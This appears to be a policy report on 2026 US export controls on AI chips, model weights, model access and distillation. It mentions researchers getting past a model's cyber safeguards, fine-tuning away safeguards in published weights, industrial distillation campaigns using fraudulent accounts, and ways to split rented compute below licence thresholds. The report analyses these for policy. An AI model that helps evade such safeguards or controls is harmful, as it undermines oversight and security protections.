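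This requirement depends on where the chips are shipped, not where the sale is invoiced, which matters for Singapore. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. According to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used there. A Singapore company that has its chips delivered straight to Japan does not need the new licence for Singapore, although § 744.24 may still apply.

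### The 50 per cent reading of the older rule

In the new rule, BIS also explains how it interprets the 2023 headquarters test in § 744.23, which applies to chips exported "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. BIS now says these words always covered chips sent to a third country on such a company's behalf. It gives two examples in the rule's preamble. In one, a Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly. In the other, the company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, with more than 50 per cent of the total computing power. BIS told companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves.

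BIS can reasonably argue that this is consistent with its 2009 opinion. That opinion concerned the cloud provider, which exports nothing by selling computing time. A company that ships a chip to Malaysia is exporting it, so BIS can ask whom the chip is for.

But the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rental or a 50 per cent threshold, and BIS let the rental market grow for three years. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, takes the opposite view, that before November 2026 the law did not bar data centers from providing remote access to users in places where the chips themselves needed a licence. BIS would have a stronger case against a supplier that knew the chips were for a particular Chinese customer than against one that sold to a data center whose tenants later turned out to be mostly Chinese.

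Nvidia was already using a similar threshold. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* cites a Financial Times report that in the summer of 2026 Nvidia's sales staff began verbally telling cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. CNBC described the limit as half of a customer's chips rather than half of its revenue. Nvidia may have learned of BIS's interpretation privately or guessed what it would be. Either way, a 2026 sales policy is poor evidence of what companies understood in 2023.

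The 50 per cent test is also hard to apply. INF Tech rents the 32 racks that Indosat bought. If those racks count as the data center, INF Tech may use all of it, but if the data center is the whole building, INF Tech's share could be much smaller. The preamble refers to "an entity", so it is unclear whether three unrelated Chinese tenants with a third of the capacity each would together count as a primary user.

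Still, the old section covers some small sites that the new one misses. For a Japanese operator buying chips for a data center in Japan, the two combine like this, if one Chinese company is the only restricted customer:

| Computing power the Chinese company can use | Half of the data center or less | More than half |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP or less | No licence under either section | Licence under § 744.23, on BIS's reading |
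| More than 12 million TPP | Licence under § 744.24 | Licence under both sections |

### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS the power to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. According to WilmerHale, the new rule appears to go further by regulating a service that foreign companies provide outside the United States.

The sceptics' best evidence is that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly extend export controls to remote access. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told Congress that "physical export controls" do not apply to remote access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had still not approved it in late November, according to Singh's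 *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. If the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

BIS could answer that an agency may support a bill just to remove doubt. Its authority looks stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. When a supplier ships new chips to a data center that it knows serves Chinese customers, BIS is applying an ordinary end-use control to an ordinary export. When an operator switches its existing chips to a Chinese customer, BIS can cite the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer, which already includes a change of use. Its authority is most doubtful for rentals that began before the rule and have not changed since.

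A court could therefore uphold most of the rule and reject the 90-day requirement. But foreign data centers may never sue BIS, because they would still need its permission for their next order of chips. The Senate bill would matter more to a provider that doesn't need new chips, and it could also cover data centers in the United States. Singh reports that Nvidia has warned customers about the bill, saying that cloud providers and their customers could face legal action.

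### What the rule still permits

A data center in Japan can still rent 757 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence if the center has enough other customers to meet the 50 per cent test. This cluster is small by 2026 standards but still useful. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and the same run would take roughly 2.7 times as long on 757 H100s, since the two chips compute at about the same speed. The threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once, but not how long it can use them. The 757 chips also have enough memory for 37 copies of Kimi K3.

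The Chinese company can then do the same with other operators. If it rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, each provides 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Together they provide 110.8 million, more than nine times the threshold. Only the customer would necessarily know the total, so no supplier would have "knowledge" of it.

Splitting capacity like this makes it harder to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and do so much less efficiently between distant sites. If the customer connected the sites well enough to train on all of them together, BIS might argue that they had become linked data centers. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed if the operators shared nothing and the customer's software linked the sites. But plenty of useful work divides easily, such as answering users' requests, testing small models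 or generating training data.

In the five countries, BIS will see licence applications from every non-American operator and monthly reports on the American ones, so it may notice the same customer appearing repeatedly. Elsewhere, it can send a supplier an "is informed" letter, but only after it spots the pattern. The counting rule is more restrictive for a single large cloud company. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted customers from the rest.

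Hidden ownership is probably the larger problem, as with the Chinese developer that rented through a front company in Kuala Lumpur. The new checks should catch more such fronts than the headquarters test alone, because they cover control as well as ownership. What a supplier should do with the answers is less clear, because the licence requirement itself still refers to headquarters and ultimate parents. Holland & Knight thinks BIS now reads "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further, describing the rule as covering any customer that people in China own or control. If a Chinese citizen owns 40 per cent of a Singapore startup and appoints its director, a cautious supplier would ask BIS before shipping.

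The presumption of knowledge works against a data center operator that refuses to answer, but not against one that gives a plausible false answer. Some operators don't know the answer themselves. In colocation, the operator provides the building, power and cooling, while a tenant brings its own servers and may rent them to others. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) said such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the chips, and that most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements with their clients.

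The Malaysian government can't yet fill this gap. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, but operators have not had to disclose their end users. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament that officials "do not even know who is importing these chips" and asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to the newspaper's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose how many controlled chips they have and gather information about their customers. A broader bill to regulate data centers is not due in Parliament until 2027.

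A Chinese company might also pay a permitted customer to train a model for it instead of renting chips. The preamble to the BIS rule extends the licence requirement to computing power supplied to a company that trains AI models for a restricted company, helps to train them or provides models to it. A Singapore developer with a contract to train a model for a company in Shenzhen is therefore covered if it uses enough computing power and the exporter has reason to know about the contract.

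Later transfers are harder to police. The Singapore developer could train a model for itself and sell the weights to the Shenzhen company a year later. The supplier broke no rule if it had no reason to expect the sale when it shipped the chips. The American control on model weights would not stop the transfer either, because BIS removed that control in the same rule. But "providing" a model could cover a great deal. BIS has not said whether a Japanese developer provides its model to a Chinese company by selling that company ordinary access to a chatbot, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

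The rule also leaves open the gap for data centers inside the United States, whose chips are never exported. According to National Law Review, nothing in § 744.24 covers them, and the preamble refers to data centers outside the United States. If Datasection's 15,000 B200s were in Virginia, a Chinese company could rent all of them without needing a licence under § 744.24. The gap is most useful to a company that rents through an American front company, because American agencies may not know whom to watch.

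### Early reactions

Chip sellers have gone further than the rule requires. Singh, citing CNBC, reports that they have told neoclouds, the specialised companies that rent out AI chips, to drop all Chinese customers if they want to keep buying. The sellers have also been looking for other buyers for chips meant for data centers with Chinese tenants. A supplier that sells only to data centers with no Chinese customers doesn't have to add up anyone's TPP or find out whether two sites are linked. This caution may close much of the gap below the threshold for now, but the gap could reopen if demand elsewhere weakens and sellers become less selective.

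Restricting rental makes smuggling more attractive. TechRadar reports that a B300 system sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026, before the rule, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites an Institute for Progress forecast that smuggling would supply 7 per cent of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, far less than rental. According to the article, the rule's effect will probably depend on how thoroughly Washington enforces it. Investors seemed to expect some effect. On 17 November, shares in the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 per cent, while shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent.

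Malaysia and Singapore chose to cooperate. Johari told Malaysian data centers to comply and promised to inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had set out the requirements, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He also wanted Washington to clarify how the rule applies to services for third parties. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites a worst-case estimate by the bank CIMB that the restrictions could lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The estimate assumes that data centers are disrupted for six months and a quarter of ongoing construction is postponed. Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would help American officials carry out checks. He added that his government already knows how advanced chips in Singapore's own data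 centers are deployed.

To support the rule, the US government blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and several entities affiliated with Megaspeed. Malaysia said it would tell data centers not to host the listed companies or provide services to them. Such listings avoid the problem of counting TPP, but officials have to identify each company by name.

Washington is less certain to keep up the pressure. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. President Trump acknowledged tension between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over Megaspeed, and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the company to protect relations with China. Lutnick's department now has to decide the licence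 applications.

China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The threat gives Washington a reason to be lenient. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, more than five weeks before existing data centers need licences, so the two governments could bargain over the rule before the licensing deadline.

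## Controls on model weights and on access to models

In January 2025, as part of the Diffusion Rule, BIS created the only general control the United States has placed on model weights, but never enforced it. In June 2026, while that control was still in the regulations, the Commerce Department went further by restricting, in a letter to one company, who could use a model, even though users never receive the weights. The rule that restricted chip rental in November 2026 also removed the control on weights.

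### The classification for weights

BIS created a separate classification number, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of the most advanced closed models. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later training, such as fine-tuning for a particular task, counted toward the total. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), BIS did not think any existing model met the criteria but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

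It is possible to estimate how much hardware this takes. Dividing a chip's TPP by 16 gives its speed with 16-bit numbers, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that speed:

- One H100: 15,832 ÷ 16 × 0.4 = 396 trillion operations per second
- 10²⁶ ÷ 396 trillion = 253 billion seconds, or about 2.9 million days

So 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days. Datasection's 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, could do it in about 86 days. The 757 H100s that a data center in Japan can still rent to a Chinese company without a licence would take more than ten years.

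Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial outside Tier 1. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in AGORA, a database of AI laws, contains an exception that would have let companies headquartered in Tier 1 keep the weights in most other countries if the data center met certain security standards.

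BIS extended the control to weights trained abroad on American chips by treating a foreign data center as a plant and the chips as its equipment. This made the weights subject to the EAR, much as a chip made in a foreign factory can be.

BIS also warned that a cloud company helping a customer with a headquarters or parent outside Tier 1 to train a 4E091 model should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the company had to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise it risked aiding and abetting a violation.

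BIS chose not to restrict access to models. Its conditions for large approved data centers allowed them to offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. BIS said it would prohibit this only if the government placed equivalent restrictions on computers inside the United States.

### Why published weights escape

4E091 did not cover "published" weights, which under the EAR are weights made available to the public without restrictions on their further distribution. According to Mondaq, the exclusion depended on the terms of a model's licence, so weights that people could download but not share might not have qualified.

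The main reason for the exclusion is that nobody can recall weights once they are public, as with Kimi K3. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also get around the built-in safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still help, but only at chokepoints.

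Controls on model weights may also raise a constitutional problem, because the encryption cases of the 1990s left it unclear whether weights are speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for that question to be settled.

A developer needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but because of the exclusion it apparently did not need one to post them online for everybody. Few developers would give away an expensive model just to avoid applying for a licence, but 4E091 was no obstacle to those that planned to publish anyway.

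BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published model. If a Chinese developer had published a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, American developers could have exported any closed model trained with fewer. BIS presumably saw no point in restricting models weaker than ones that are free to download, but training operations are a poor measure of strength. If Moonshot's claim about Kimi K3's efficiency is right, a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations could be much better than a less efficient published one trained with 4 × 10²⁶, and it would still have been exempt.

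Developers could also build on published weights. 4E091 allowed a company to train a published model further, keep the result closed and export it without a licence, as long as the added training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. If the published model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, the company could have added 2 × 10²⁵ operations of private training. That much fine-tuning could be enough to make a general model much better at something dangerous.

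### What the removal leaves uncovered

Removing 4E091 changed little in practice, because BIS had never enforced it. But Morgan Lewis had warned that BIS might start enforcing it without writing a new rule, and the removal ended that possibility.

American developers can now send the weights of their best closed models to most foreign companies without a capability-based licence. End-use controls presumably still apply, for example if the recipient works for Chinese military intelligence. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, so they are unlikely to send them to a Chinese competitor. The gap matters more when a developer wants to install its model in a foreign data center, because its own interests may then favour the transfer.

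Weights trained abroad are even less restricted. A Chinese company that rents chips in a third country gets most of the benefit when it takes the trained model home. 4E091 would have required a licence for that if the model was large enough. The remote access rule does not replace this requirement. BIS can use § 744.24 to limit how many chips a Chinese company rents, but National Law Review's list of the items it covers does not include the weights trained on those chips.

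The removal also widens the gap for data centers in the United States. BIS's warning to cloud companies covered American sites too, so a company in Virginia that trained a very large model for a Chinese customer would have had to ask about the weights. § 744.24 does not cover that data center, and with 4E091 gone, the exported weights no longer have their own entry on the Commerce Control List.

### The June 2026 letters

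Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking abilities. On 9 June 2026 it released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to find software flaws. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

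Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reportedly found a way around the safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass could help someone operate a cyberweapon and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. The government published no evidence that would help outsiders choose between them.

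In a letter received on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Mythos 5 or Fable 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement also covered access by many of Anthropic's own employees.

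The company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It had no way to screen users by nationality, so it shut off both models that evening, even for Americans, whose access Lutnick had not restricted. Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the letter also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The letter did not cover Fable 5, the version with safeguards for public use, so Fable 5 remained unavailable for longer than the more dangerous Mythos 5.

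The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, after a 19-day shutdown. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models, and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. The government never published these terms in the Federal Register, so other developers could not use them to learn what they would have to do to avoid a similar order.

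In the meantime, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect its users' citizenship and nationality. If it collects this information, it may be able to comply with another order by cutting off only foreign users. American customers would keep their access, but the US government would also face fewer drawbacks in issuing such an order.

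### What allied governments could use

Allied governments lost access to both models on 12 June along with everyone else, and the second letter probably did not restore it. Reddie describes the trusted partners as major American firms and government agencies, and thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, puts them at more than 100 American institutions. A British engineer at one of these American firms could therefore use Mythos 5 in the last days of June, while the British government apparently could not. The US government has not published how it chose the partners, so a private arrangement with an ally is possible, but there is no public sign of one.

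Allies could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions later that month.

Allies also had substitutes throughout. The order named only two models, so allies could still use Anthropic's older models and competing models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They could also download GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in mid-June. American government evaluators judged it about as good overall as a leading American model released roughly six months earlier. That may be good enough for most office work, but a six-month lag matters to a government that wants to find flaws in its own networks before an attacker does.

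At the G7 summit in June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them. Washington can stop an American company from serving an ally. An ally that runs a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own computers does not face that risk, because no government can switch the copy off.

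### Whether an answer is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was § 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the provision before. The second was § 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

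Both grounds assume that Anthropic exports something when a foreigner uses its model. But Anthropic kept the weights of Fable 5 on servers it controlled, and a user in Toronto sent a question and got back text. Lutnick's order covers that user only if the text, or the ability to ask for it, counts as an export of the model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this a considerable stretch, because a user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The agency's earlier advice on cloud computing and its support for the Remote Access Security Act also count against the order, as they do against the remote access rule.

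The government's best reply is probably that users can train another model on the answers (distillation), so access eventually gives them much of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to object code. A skilled programmer can often work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, an ordinary answer shouldn't count as a release merely because distillation is possible. The analogy is persuasive for a user who asks a few questions about a contract, but less so for a company that sends millions of requests to copy the model.

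The geographic scope is also hard to defend. Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence users in particular countries, but the licence requirement applied to every foreign person in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq (2026), found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly, though it accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. BIS had normally used "is informed" letters for dealings with specific parties, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

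A model may not be "technology" in the legal sense. The Export Control Reform Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name one. The EAR's definition includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown points out that it has done so since at least 1996. Its drafters cannot have had AI systems like these in mind.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests a better argument for the government. If a model gives a user instructions for building a cyberweapon, those instructions may themselves be technology, because they are information necessary to develop a controlled item, and the developer has clearly released them. This would justify a licence requirement for dangerous answers. To justify requiring a licence for all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers, which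 was the point the two sides disputed.

The order's legal basis was strongest for employees. An Anthropic employee who can open the weights file has access to the model itself, and both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review think the deemed-export rule could cover that access. But those employees may also have to repair the safeguards. The second letter exempted them for Mythos 5.

The government might instead have tried using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers transactions more broadly than the EAR do. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. However, the act bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

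A customer, Legion LegalTech, took these questions to court on 23 June. The American company, which makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around it. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing in part that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

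Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. The government's legal position may be weak, but another developer given a similar order could also make a deal long before a judge rules, because a company whose main product is offline has little time to litigate.

### Weights, outputs or access

The dispute involved three possible objects of control, and a rule for any one of them leaves a different gap.

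| Object of control | What needs a licence | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sending the file abroad, or letting a foreign employee open it | Published weights, and everyone who uses the model without holding the file |
| Particular outputs | Answers that contain controlled technical information | Dangerous answers that the developer fails to recognise |
| Access | Any use by a foreign person | Answers that a permitted user passes on, and comparable models from other developers |

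Controls on model outputs have the clearest legal basis. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, existing law already covers some outputs, because controls on technical information depend on its content, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. Working with an expert on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for military items, the Law Reform Institute put straightforward questions to models from four leading American developers. Each produced information that the ITAR would probably control, in at least one category of weapon or military equipment. Nobody built anything from the answers, so the test does not show whether they would work.

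If such an answer goes to someone in China, Just Security argues that the developer is the exporter, since it built the system and decides who may use it. This conflicts with BIS's 2009 opinion, under which a cloud company did not export its customers' results because the customers got the main benefit from them. But a cloud customer in 2009 ran its own program, while a chatbot user relies on the developer's model to produce the information. If the developer is the exporter, it could be liable even when a user tricked the model into answering, because civil penalties do not depend on intent.

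Developers would find it very hard to comply. An expert can take hours to decide whether a document contains controlled information, while a model answers in seconds. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States and be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about who they are and where they are. The developer would also have to know whether the information was already public, which is difficult when a model has combined facts from many sources. Blocking every doubtful answer would make the model much less useful to engineers and scientists. Just Security therefore recommends strict standards for the most sensitive subjects and more tolerance elsewhere.

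A control on access avoids these judgments because the developer doesn't have to know what an answer contains, but it also stops much harmless use. It has a loophole too, at least as Lutnick worded it. The EAR treat a company incorporated in the United States as American for this purpose, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Delaware would not have been a "foreign person", though its Chinese employees would have been. An American employee of the subsidiary could have asked the model questions and emailed the answers to Shanghai, unless the answers themselves were controlled. The chip rules cover this kind of buyer through the headquarters test, at least outside the United States.

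Other companies also build products on a model and sell them to their own customers, which makes it harder for the developer to know who the final user is. And an order to one developer does not restrict the others. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, a foreign hacker could have used that model instead.

The weights of a closed model are the simplest thing to control, since the developer knows where it has sent them and has its own reasons to keep them secret. But a rule on weights alone would have had no effect on the use that worried the government in June, because the user of a hosted model can get help with an attack without the weights being transferred. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use 0Y521, a temporary classification already in the EAR, to publish technical criteria for the models that worry it. Developers would then at least know before release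 which models need a licence.

### The voluntary pre-release framework

On 2 June, ten days before the first letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It created a framework under which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, mainly to look for dangerous cyber capabilities. The order expressly does not require a licence or approval.

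The framework could in principle prevent another sudden shutdown. If officials find a problem before release, the developer can fix it or delay the release before any customer depends on the model. For weights that a developer intends to publish, this review is also the last chance to address a problem. But it is unclear which models the framework covers, and a Tech Policy Press commentary argued in August that open models should not be exempt from requirements to reduce their risks. Chinese developers such as Moonshot have no reason to submit their models to an American review.

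The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed how the process could restrict access without an export order. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first release the model only to a few organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The company called this a short-term step. The limited release lasted two weeks, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Foreign customers had to wait, much as they did for Fable 5, but nobody had to decide whether access was an export, because OpenAI had agreed to the government's request.

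Critics doubt that developers can refuse the framework in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only", and HSF Kramer thinks the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky not to take part. But taking part offers limited protection, since Anthropic had shown Fable 5 to the government before releasing it and still received the letter of 12 June.

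An administration official said in early August that the framework was final, but the White House has kept it secret. De Mooy accepts that the government has to keep its tests secret, but proposes that it publish the thresholds for review, as it has long done for encryption and computer hardware. Developers can design a model to stay just below public thresholds, as chip designers can with TPP. Secret thresholds are harder to avoid deliberately, but a developer outside the process can't tell whether its model should go through it.

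The secrecy also affects allies. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An American company that wanted to let British officials test a new model before release could not find out from any public document whether this was allowed.

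## Copying a model's abilities through its outputs

A company can copy much of what a model does without having its weights. It pays for access, asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The chip rules don't restrict this technique, known as distillation, and each request can look like ordinary use.

### How distillation works

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. A developer that distils its own model can see the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word, and can train the student to match all of them. An outside customer usually sees only the text. It collects questions x and answers y, then adjusts the student to make those answers more likely, by minimising

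loss = −average of log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer. A student that was certain to write every answer itself would have a loss of zero.

Developers can train a model on a small number of another model's answers. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers short of computing power like this method because they pay for a difficult answer once and can reuse it indefinitely.

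The teacher can also grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude do this using a scoring guide. DeepSeek could then use the grades in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and learns from its scores. Distillers particularly want the reasoning that leads to an answer. This reasoning shows how a model breaks down a problem, uses a tool or corrects a mistake, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

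### What the student learns

*A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, argues that distillation can transfer abilities such as task competence, instruction-following and reasoning patterns, but that the original developer's safeguards transfer less well. This is plausible, because a company collecting useful answers has little reason to collect refusals. Distillation also can't transfer safeguards such as monitoring and account bans, which are not part of the model.

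A student can also score well on tests while behaving differently from its teacher. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the student and teacher still gave substantially different probabilities to possible outputs. Other work it cites found that distillation can change a model's social biases in ways that standard tests don't show. There is still little research on exactly which behaviours carry over.

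The case of the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) shows why American officials worry about skills spreading without safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Zhipu of distilling cyber skills from leading American models. But Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. Zhipu must therefore have learned from other models, done much of the work itself, or both.

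Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model does, and the student model still needs chips for training. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could be left waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. This risk is lower for a company that also does good research of its own.

### The evidence against Chinese developers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this kind of copying. It accused three Chinese developers of it in February 2026 and Alibaba in a June letter to senators. Eastland describes the letter in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. An exchange here means one request and its answer.

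| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 for the first three developers | Reasoning, grading, answers that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, within the same total | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Within the same total | Coding, tool use |
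| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic traced the first three campaigns through network addresses and information attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which would be unusual for thousands of unrelated customers. CyberScoop reports that in September Anthropic put the peak of the Alibaba-linked activity at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

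Outsiders can't check these figures because Anthropic holds the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But OpenAI has made similar accusations. It told Congress in February that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to a Reuters report by Seetharaman and Arámburo.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the pieces of words that models process) since at least late 2024, and says the Chinese government was likely aware. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development.

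The details in the advisory don't fully support that conclusion. The agencies write that DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025 and well after the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

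The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for only about a month in total before Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. The data could have improved the last stages of K3's training, but Moonshot is very unlikely to have built the whole model on it.

### How much of China's progress it explains

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Its Commerce Ministry called distillation "a common practice" that American companies also use, and accused Washington of double standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator what separates ordinary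 use of a foreign model from organised collection.

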